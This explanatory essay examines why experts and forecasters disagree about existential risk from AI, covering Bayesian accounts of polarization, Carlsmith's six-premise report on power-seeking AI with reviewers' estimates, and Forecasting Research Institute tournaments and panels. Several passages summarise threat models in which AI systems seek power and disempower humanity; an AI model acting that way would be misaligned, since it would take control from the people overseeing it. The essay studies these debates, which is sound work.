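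Their main analysis is stricter because it requires the two people to agree on how everything in the situation is related and lets them differ only in their starting probabilities. Such people must always move in the same direction if the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, but they can move in opposite directions if it also depends on another factor they disagree about.

In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deters crime and another that found it doesn't. On average, both sides became more confident. To see how reasonable people could respond this way, suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. Bob is 80% sure of the opposite on each point. Both believe that studies find the truth 90% of the time if the expert consensus is correct,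 but only 50% of the time if it is wrong, because researchers' biases then distort the results. The chance of getting two contradictory studies in a given order is therefore 9% if the consensus is correct and 25% if it is wrong. So the contradiction is evidence that the experts are wrong, and since Alice and Bob each think the experts are probably on the other side, each becomes more confident. Alice's probability that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

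In a 1991 study that is the closest parallel to AI incidents, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that the operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have believed that breakdowns are inevitable but that safe plants contain them, while opponents believed that safe plants don't have breakdowns. Given those beliefs, both reactions are correct. A report that an AI company caught a dangerous behaviour before release can likewise be read as evidence that AI development is safe or that it is unsafe.

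Jern and colleagues show that the results of these experiments can't rule out that people reasoned this way, but they don't claim that people did. In their simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, between 5% and 12% of cases produced divergence, depending on the setup. That is common enough to take seriously, but it gives no reason to assume that any particular dispute is of this kind.

Standard Bayesian reasoning can't justify predictable shifts in opinion. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, it requires a person's current probability to equal her own best estimate of her future probability. Ana can expect next year's news to change her probability, but she can't expect it to rise on average. In the example, she has a 26% chance of seeing a report and going to 31%, and a 74% chance of seeing none and falling to 2.7%, which averages out to 10%. Yet people do often predict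 the direction in which their opinions will shift. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that people's beliefs often evolve predictably as they sort themselves into ideological groups, and that most rational explanations of polarization fail to account for this. He thinks predictable polarization can be rational too, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions. Under those assumptions, a person who joins a company or movement knowing that its members will make her more or less worried about AI should already have made that change.

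### One argument, many estimates

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a report in 2021 on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked other people to read the report and give their own probabilities, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

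The overall probabilities in the twelve published reviews ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the highest. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4%, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%. In a separate 2023 exercise, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report, and their combined estimate was 1%.

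| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
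| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, about a hundred times Garfinkel's product. The gap comes from multiplying moderate differences that all go in the same direction. Kokotajlo's probability is 5 times Garfinkel's on the difficulty of building safe systems, 3 times on disempowerment, 2.6 times on feasibility, and less than twice on each of the rest. Almost all of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's, by contrast, comes from two of Thorstad's numbers, 0.1% and 0.5%. The twelve reviewers disagreed most about the premises on safe design and disempowerment, although their feasibility estimates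 also ranged from 10% to over 99%.

The superforecasters were more willing than Carlsmith to accept the premises about technology, and gave higher probabilities to the first three. They disagreed with him about what happens after unsafe systems exist, especially whether people would lose control completely. Showing that unsafe systems are easy to build by accident would do little to reduce that disagreement, because the superforecasters already thought such accidents were likely.

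The reviews also show people agreeing on considerations without agreeing on numbers. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel accepted a large part of the report, and Carlsmith agreed with several of his criticisms. One was that AI able to do all of engineering might look less like a single mind and more like a corporation made up of many interacting systems. Garfinkel was more optimistic about that case, and thought it would make comparisons with human institutions more useful than comparisons with human evolution. He found the argument that most goals lead to power-seeking the least convincing part of the report. He was also unsure which futures would count as disempowerment, so estimates for that premise may vary partly because people were answering different questions.

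Carlsmith and Kokotajlo had a similar exchange about timing. Both expected language models to keep improving with scale, at least for a while, but they disagreed about whether this would lead to systems that plan and act in the way the report describes. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance of such systems by 2030, and Kokotajlo gave 50%. They made the same prediction about the data but drew different conclusions from it, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

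Some reviewers thought the method pushed numbers down. When people break a claim into many steps, they may hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, or forget that later steps become more likely once the earlier ones are true. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He allowed that the number of steps might have lowered the result. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. But a bias shared by every reviewer can't explain why they differ from one another. A year later, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

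### Causes more than facts

Twelve reviews are a small sample of the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for points of disagreement in the transcripts of hundreds of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often has AI researchers and executives as guests. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests and searched for contradictions between their premises.

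Of some 9,200 pairs, 82% reached incompatible conclusions. The researchers then identified the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. Of these, 40% were about causal beliefs, 26% about forecasts, and only 19% about current facts, although current facts were 39% of the premises in these arguments. Disputes over values were also less common than their share of the premises would suggest.

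In the exchange that the models constructed between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and notes that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people would get no second chance after an existential failure. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about current AI, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures. More broadly, Koçak and colleagues say that optimists treat AI as an artifact its designers can control, while pessimists treat it as a process whose abilities and failures emerge in ways nobody foresees.

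This evidence has clear weaknesses. What guests said in public may not be why they hold their views. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole set rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction but less so about the later step of deciding which disagreements are fundamental. Still, the result fits the Carlsmith reviews, where participants mostly accepted the same facts.

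Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to change as evidence accumulates, and research to narrow causal disagreements. That is probably right when both sides can agree on a test beforehand. Otherwise, people's causal beliefs determine how they read the evidence. If a company detects a dangerous AI system and shuts it down, LeCun can count the shutdown as another successful countermeasure, while Yampolskiy can say that it is little evidence about a system that nobody can shut down.

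### Whether it is reasonable to have different priors

It may still be that one side, or both, should have started somewhere else. Aumann thought people should differ only because their information differs. The economist Stephen Morris disputed this in a 1995 article on the common prior assumption. Bayesian rationality requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and to change correctly with evidence, but it doesn't specify a starting point. Economists let people have different tastes without calling any of them irrational, and Morris thought nobody had justified requiring them to have identical priors. The justification usually proposed is learning, which works best where people have long shared experience of similar cases, and they don't have that with advanced AI.

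Hanson replied to this kind of defence in 2006 by asking where priors come from. Suppose Ana's 20% and Ben's 2% are due to temperament, which comes from genes and upbringing. Ana can ask what she would believe if she knew how people get their temperaments but not which one she got. If she thinks the process has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, learning that she is the anxious one gives her no information about AI, and she has no reason to prefer her prior to Ben's. She can consistently keep hers only if she thinks that whatever produced it was more likely to lead to the truth. So if both reason this way, their priors can differ only if they also disagree about where those priors came from.

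This argument asks people to imagine themselves before they had any opinions, and nobody was ever in that position. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a related objection by the economist Faruk Gul, who questioned whether a common prior means anything when there was no earlier stage at which people held it. Even so, Hanson's question is a good one to put to AI forecasters, and they can answer it. Superforecasters can say that they learned to expect slow change from questions on which they proved accurate. The concerned group can say that those questions were mostly about geopolitics over periods of up to two years, and that none of them involved anything like advanced AI. The two groups therefore disagree about the origins of their priors, specifically about whether a record on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

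Philosophers discuss a simpler version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence, are equally good at judging it, and reach different answers. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. It seems clear that each should now think the two answers about equally likely. The equal weight view extends this to disagreements in general. Thomas Kelly objects that this view ignores the evidence itself. If Ana judged the evidence correctly and Ben made a mistake, the evidence still supports Ana's answer, and she shouldn't have to change her view as much as Ben does just because he is usually as reliable as she is.

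Equal weight is hard to apply to forecasts about AI, partly because there is more than one way to split the difference. The midpoint between 0.12% and 20% is about 10% in percentage points, but 1.7% in odds, where the midpoint is the same number of doublings from each side. A skeptic could accept 1.7% much more easily than 10%. It can also be hard to agree on who counts as a peer. Adam Elga, who defends equal weight, observes that people in broad disputes disagree about many related matters too, and so have usually already concluded that their opponents are worse judges of the subject. A concerned researcher who thinks skeptics misunderstand how AI systems acquire goals, and underestimate how quickly the technology moves, won't regard them as equally good judges of catastrophe. That conclusion may be fair or merely convenient, and the researcher's own confidence doesn't help to tell which.

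Carlsmith didn't change his estimate much when the superforecasters put the risk at 1%. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much to defer to their record on such long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk is lower than he does. But he recognized that a higher estimate from them would have made him more confident in his view, so their lower one had to make him at least somewhat less confident.

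## What happened when opposing forecasters tried to persuade each other

Aumann's theorem describes people who talk to each other, and the Forecasting Research Institute has twice arranged for people who disagree about AI to talk at length. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters had four months to try to persuade each other, with prize money for succeeding. In 2023 it gave 22 people from opposite camps eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. The forecasts stayed far apart both times, but the 2023 project showed much more clearly why.

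### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to an account by Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts came from several fields because the questions covered nuclear war, climate change and disease as well as AI. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and reasoning.

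It is hard to pay people for accurately forecasting whether humanity will be extinct by 2100, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize for correctly predicting extinction. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the results on Astral Codex Ten, the organizers instead rewarded people for arguments that persuaded others, and for accuracy on nearer events that could lead to a disaster, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. They also rewarded people for correctly guessing other participants' forecasts, which the organizers could check immediately.

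The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rosenberg and colleagues give these medians for AI by 2100:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts put the odds of catastrophe about six times as high as the superforecasters did, and the odds of extinction about eight times as high. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

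The experts thought every route to extinction was more likely than the superforecasters did, but the difference was much larger for AI than for nuclear war or disease. Alexander points out that the two groups agreed well when they had a record to extrapolate from, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about things that have never happened.

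Part of the gap between superforecasters and experts arose because the superforecasters doubted that powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1% on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. That is still only a third of the experts' estimate, which did not assume AGI.

### Why so few people changed their minds

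Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They think the result would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when the outcome won't embarrass them, as it could with a forecast of next year's election but not with one for 2100.

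The participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run, but not about the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings fit the biased-search explanation, but the extreme long-run forecasts fit other explanations too. A person who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses human ability would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100 without any bias. The overestimate is harder to explain without bias. If Ana expects Ben to say 10% and he says 0.4%, she should lower her own forecast unless she already thinks poorly of his judgment. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters also didn't move. Bayesians who start from different priors and already know the same facts have no reason to move either, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of the stalemate came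 from biased searching.

Peter McCluskey was more worried about AI than most of the other superforecasters in the tournament. By his own account, he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people take AI risk seriously, that he had mostly forgotten smart people could see recent progress as hype. He came to the tournament unprepared to argue with them.

McCluskey also thought the discussions were too thin. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory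 of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected the man had other similar doubts that they never discussed. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that comments and messages became less frequent as the tournament went on.

Critics also questioned how much the experts knew about AI and its risks. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. The organizers say their sample included well-published AI researchers from top industrial and academic laboratories, so his teams may not have been representative. Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

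Before the tournament, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. The superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, didn't impress him, but he thought it would be hypocritical to want other people to trust experts and then ignore these ones, so he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. Aumann's theorem calls for this kind of update, because it responds to other people's numbers even when their reasons are unconvincing. His new estimate was still far above those of both groups.

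### The 2023 collaboration

The institute designed its next project partly to test these criticisms. From April 1 to May 31, 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for it. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, they sought 11 people who would put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain their view clearly. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of these people also had strong public records on short-range forecasts. Recruiting this way addressed the complaint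 that nobody in the tournament could make a good case for AI risk, but it also gave a funder with a long-standing interest in AI risk some influence over who represented the concerned side.

Participants could do three to ten hours of paid work a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the researchers gave the skeptics more to do. The skeptics were asked to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. The concerned group had no similar program on the skeptics' views. The skeptics also tended to spend more time by choice on their forecasts and explanations.

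Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions with observable answers that would change someone's mind about catastrophe. A moderator steered about 35 of these calls. Most of the other discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators intervened a few times when people became combative. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, but the researchers expect one of the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the camps when its answer is known in 2030.

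### How far the forecasts moved

The forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved as follows.

| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Measured in odds, the two groups moved by similar proportions. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter and the skeptics' rose by a fifth, which reduced the ratio between them from about 330 to 208. The skeptics' mean fell, moving away from the concerned group, but this may be due to one person, since the drop in the highest skeptic forecast from 3% to 2% is enough to explain the change.

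Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered them, and another raised his only to correct a typing error. So half of the 22 participants moved toward the other camp, but most of the concerned participants who moved gave reasons that had little to do with the skeptics.

Three of those six cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were beginning to take an interest. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely, and mentioned a public statement on the dangers of AI by many of the field's leading figures. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had barely considered in their original estimate. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often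 other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

The participant who learned about extinctions is the clearest case of someone who may have changed a forecast because of the discussion. Participants said the news influenced them more than the other camp did. But people aren't always good judges of why they change their minds, and the project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the same news without taking part, so there is no way to know how much the forecasts would have moved anyway.

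The skeptics also could not have expected to change their forecasts much. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, because her possible future probabilities have to average 0.1%. If the concerned group had persuaded one skeptic in ten to go from 0.1% to 1%, that would have been about as much persuasion as the skeptics could have expected beforehand, and the median would barely have changed.

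The researchers also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The concerned participant's odds were 47 times the skeptic's, a much smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe. So part of the skeptics' doubt was about whether anything could kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places, or prevent the survivors from ever recovering. But most of the disagreement remained even when the question allowed for up to three billion survivors.

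### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared how each group described its own case with how the other group described it.

The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard even for an AI that can kill a lot of people, and that theoretical arguments shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned participants included all three points when they summarized the skeptics' case. The concerned group argued that AI is progressing quickly, that nobody knows how to give AI systems safe goals, that systems with very different goals are likely to seek power, and that companies have short-term incentives to be careless. The skeptics reported these points accurately when they summarized the concerned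 group's case, but they put much more emphasis than the concerned group did on being very cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. They judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants complained, unprompted, that it hadn't. Seven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three dissatisfied.

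The skeptics may have understood the concerned group better than the concerned group understood them. The main points that the researchers found in the concerned group's summaries leave out two of the skeptics' six main arguments, though individual answers touch on both. These are that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. Both are close to what the researchers eventually identified as the main sources of the disagreement. The concerned group spent 31 hours on the project, with no assigned reading from the other side, while the skeptics spent 80, which could explain why the concerned group might have missed more.

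Someone can understand an opponent's argument and still not trust the opponent's judgment. The researchers asked participants to suppose that, by 2030, at least three out of five named AI safety researchers had halved their own estimates of catastrophe. The concerned group would become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One of them explained that the safety researchers seem to think very differently, so whether he followed them would depend on why they had changed their minds. Trust in the other side's reasoning is probably the Aumann condition that failed most clearly in the project.

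### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed more when the researchers, at a participant's suggestion, asked about a wider range of outcomes over a much longer period. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of three outcomes, which were human extinction, a 50% fall in population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a careers advice organization, leads with this result.

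The two groups expected these outcomes at very different times.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' column adds up to about 110%. Medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%, but the mismatch shows that the total is only approximate. The skeptics put the risk over a thousand years at 30% or 40%, depending on which rows one uses.

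Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the skeptics gave a median answer of 2450 and the concerned group gave 2045. Three skeptics said never. They argued that the last few percent of tasks may be important and hard to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities will probably lag behind cognitive ones. They also thought people might decide against using such systems widely or find them too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, and the median concerned participant gave 4%.

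This agreement is of limited use because no one has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and similar totals may be a coincidence when they come from such different expectations. On extinction by 2100, the groups remained as far apart as before. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause it was 12% and the skeptics' was 0.02%, a factor of about 680 in odds. Some of the difference in dates may come from wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people chose to defer to AI advisers that really represented their interests.

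Many skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk is a high risk, and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance. People who agree about what to do may not need to agree on a probability.

The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. But each group was divided about how such growth would affect the chance of an existential catastrophe. Across the two groups, ten people thought it would make one more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw fast growth as a sign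 that people can control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI is coming.

### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues also considered whether the two groups have different views of the world in general. Both groups accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claims are extraordinary. It can seem extraordinary that AI would kill everyone when humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humanity would keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

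Skeptics tended to list the events that human extinction would require, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Three skeptics named this long chain of necessary events as their main disagreement with the other group. Some concerned participants thought that survival requires a long chain of events instead. If extinction requires five events that each have a 70% chance, its probability is 17%, but if survival requires five such events, the probability of extinction is 83%. People have to decide which list to make before they estimate anything. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers had a similar worry about his six steps.

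The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps of logic. The skeptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting, because they thought the world is complicated and rarely turns out as theories predict.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence about understanding. The researchers noticed these themes in what people wrote and said, but they didn't measure anyone's general outlook, and they say a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. It is also easy to attribute any disagreement that remains after discussion to worldviews. A better test would be whether the same people divide the same way on other subjects where theory and past experience point in different directions. The institute is interested in studying this.

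The institute also considers whether the two groups differ in personality. The skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group is more open to new experiences. These are only impressions, since each group had 11 people and the groups were recruited in different ways.

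### The limits of the 2023 project

The project had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such disagreements are among people who know about AI. It also left out people with intermediate views, who may be easier to persuade. Nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so differences between the groups could come from their training and habits as well as their views about AI. The participants' task was to explain their disagreement, and they had no particular reason to resolve it.

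The project also took place at an unusual time, just after GPT-4 came out. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public were responding to AI risk. If that response weakened, the same reasoning would lead them to raise their forecasts again, and the convergence could reverse without anyone reconsidering an argument.

More intensive contact might work better. The institute suggests trying smaller groups of people who work well together, more time, and meetings in person. But 25 to 100 hours per person is already far more than most people who disagree about AI spend on their opponents' views.

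### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

The institute says it is still unclear whether disagreements about AI are unusually stubborn, since a similar project on another subject might have gone the same way. The closest comparison is with scientists who have joined adversarial collaborations to settle disputes in their own fields. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. Tetlock also worked on both of the institute's projects.

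The researchers asked the scientists whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classified as complicated. For example, some said the results had shown when each theory holds. One participant said people just open their minds a little wider. No participant said the results had favored the other side more than their own, and five said their adversary hadn't changed enough in light of the evidence.

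These figures probably make adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody who had started a collaboration and failed to finish it replied. The scientists also described their own changes of belief from memory, while the forecasters gave numbers before and after. Half of the AI forecasters moved at least slightly toward the other side, so as a group they don't look especially stubborn by comparison.

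Unlike the forecasters, the scientists agreed on an experiment, ran it and saw the results. They had new evidence as well as new arguments, but most of them still didn't report a clear change in their views. This may be reasonable. An arbiter who had overseen several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't warranted it, because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

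Adversaries may also agree on a test that doesn't address their real disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. Each theory has to make a prediction about the experiment, and the compromises this requires can leave the researchers testing something peripheral. Some theories also need extra assumptions to make any prediction, so their supporters have little confidence in it and lose little if it fails. Forecasters face much the same difficulty when they disagree about 2100 but look for a question about AI that will have an answer by 2030.

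Liv Boeree also tried to bring opposing views on AI together in public. She hosted what she calls an "anti-debate" on AI policy between Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 65% was among the highest estimates in the Carlsmith reviews, and the policy writer Dean Ball. Boeree explains that they began with an ordinary debate about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. They then had to make the best case for each other's views, criticize their own arguments, and look for a synthesis or a new solution. The format, which Boeree describes as experimental, resembles the paired calls of 2023, but with an audience. She asked viewers which speaker they found more compelling, but their answers don't show whether either speaker changed his mind.

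### Newcomers and people who already know the arguments

Audiences can change their minds much more than the forecasters did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares, who had given the highest estimate in the Carlsmith reviews, spoke for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

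About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven probability ranges for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The results depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

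| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's familiarity with the topic had no significant relationship with their estimates. After an hour of shared arguments, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates, so groups that began with similar views had diverged. The newcomers' confidence also rose more than anyone else's.

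Several things limit these results. Soares was both the main speaker and an author of the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Although the survey was anonymous, people may have felt some pressure to report more worry right after hearing him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems with the audience. They also warn that only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, so the fall among experts may be due to chance. The survey didn't check whether the changes lasted. The question also assumed that companies face little outside interference, which excluded government action, the most common reason the concerned participants gave for lowering their forecasts in 2023.

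The pattern still makes sense in Bayesian terms. An argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't already taken it into account, so people who know the debate well should usually move less. If most of the skeptics had already met the main arguments in the tournament, that would also explain why 80 hours of work moved them so little. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Alexander complained that many tournament participants had not really met those arguments, and the skeptics who then spent weeks on them in 2023 still ended at 0.12%.

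## How forecasts moved as results came in

In 2022 and 2023, forecasters mostly argued about evidence that both sides already had. Since then, AI systems have kept producing new results, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tracked how experts and superforecasters respond to them. It has also begun scoring each group's 2022 forecasts against what happened.

### Nine months on a standing panel

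The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute sends the panel new questions every month and plans to continue until 2028. Because the same people keep answering, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds, which surveys of different people each time can't show.

The first question the institute repeated was how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answer on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, agriculture is at 9, and the rise of humans is at 10. Each panelist divides 100% among the levels, and the institute calculates an expected level from those probabilities. Someone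 who gives half to level 7 and half to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked this in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, with these average results:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows come from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Both groups' forecasts rose, but the superforecasters' rose twice as much, so the gap between the groups halved from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 is equivalent to the average superforecaster moving 39% of her probability up by one level. Over the same months, the experts' lead over the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the superforecasters' lead doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

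Most people's forecasts changed little, and the large changes went in both directions. After nine months of the same public news, 74% of the 264 people were within one level of their first forecast, 15% (about 40 people) had gone up by more than one level, and 11% (29 people) had gone down by more than one level. One level is a large difference, the same as between credit cards and electricity, so someone who went from 7.1 to 8.0 would still count among the 74%.

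Two groups' average forecasts can converge while the individual forecasts spread out. Suppose two experts forecast 7 and 9 and two superforecasters forecast 7 and 8, so the group averages are 8 and 7.5. If one member of each group then moves to 6 and the other to 10, both averages become 8, but the four forecasts now range from 6 to 10 instead of from 7 to 9.

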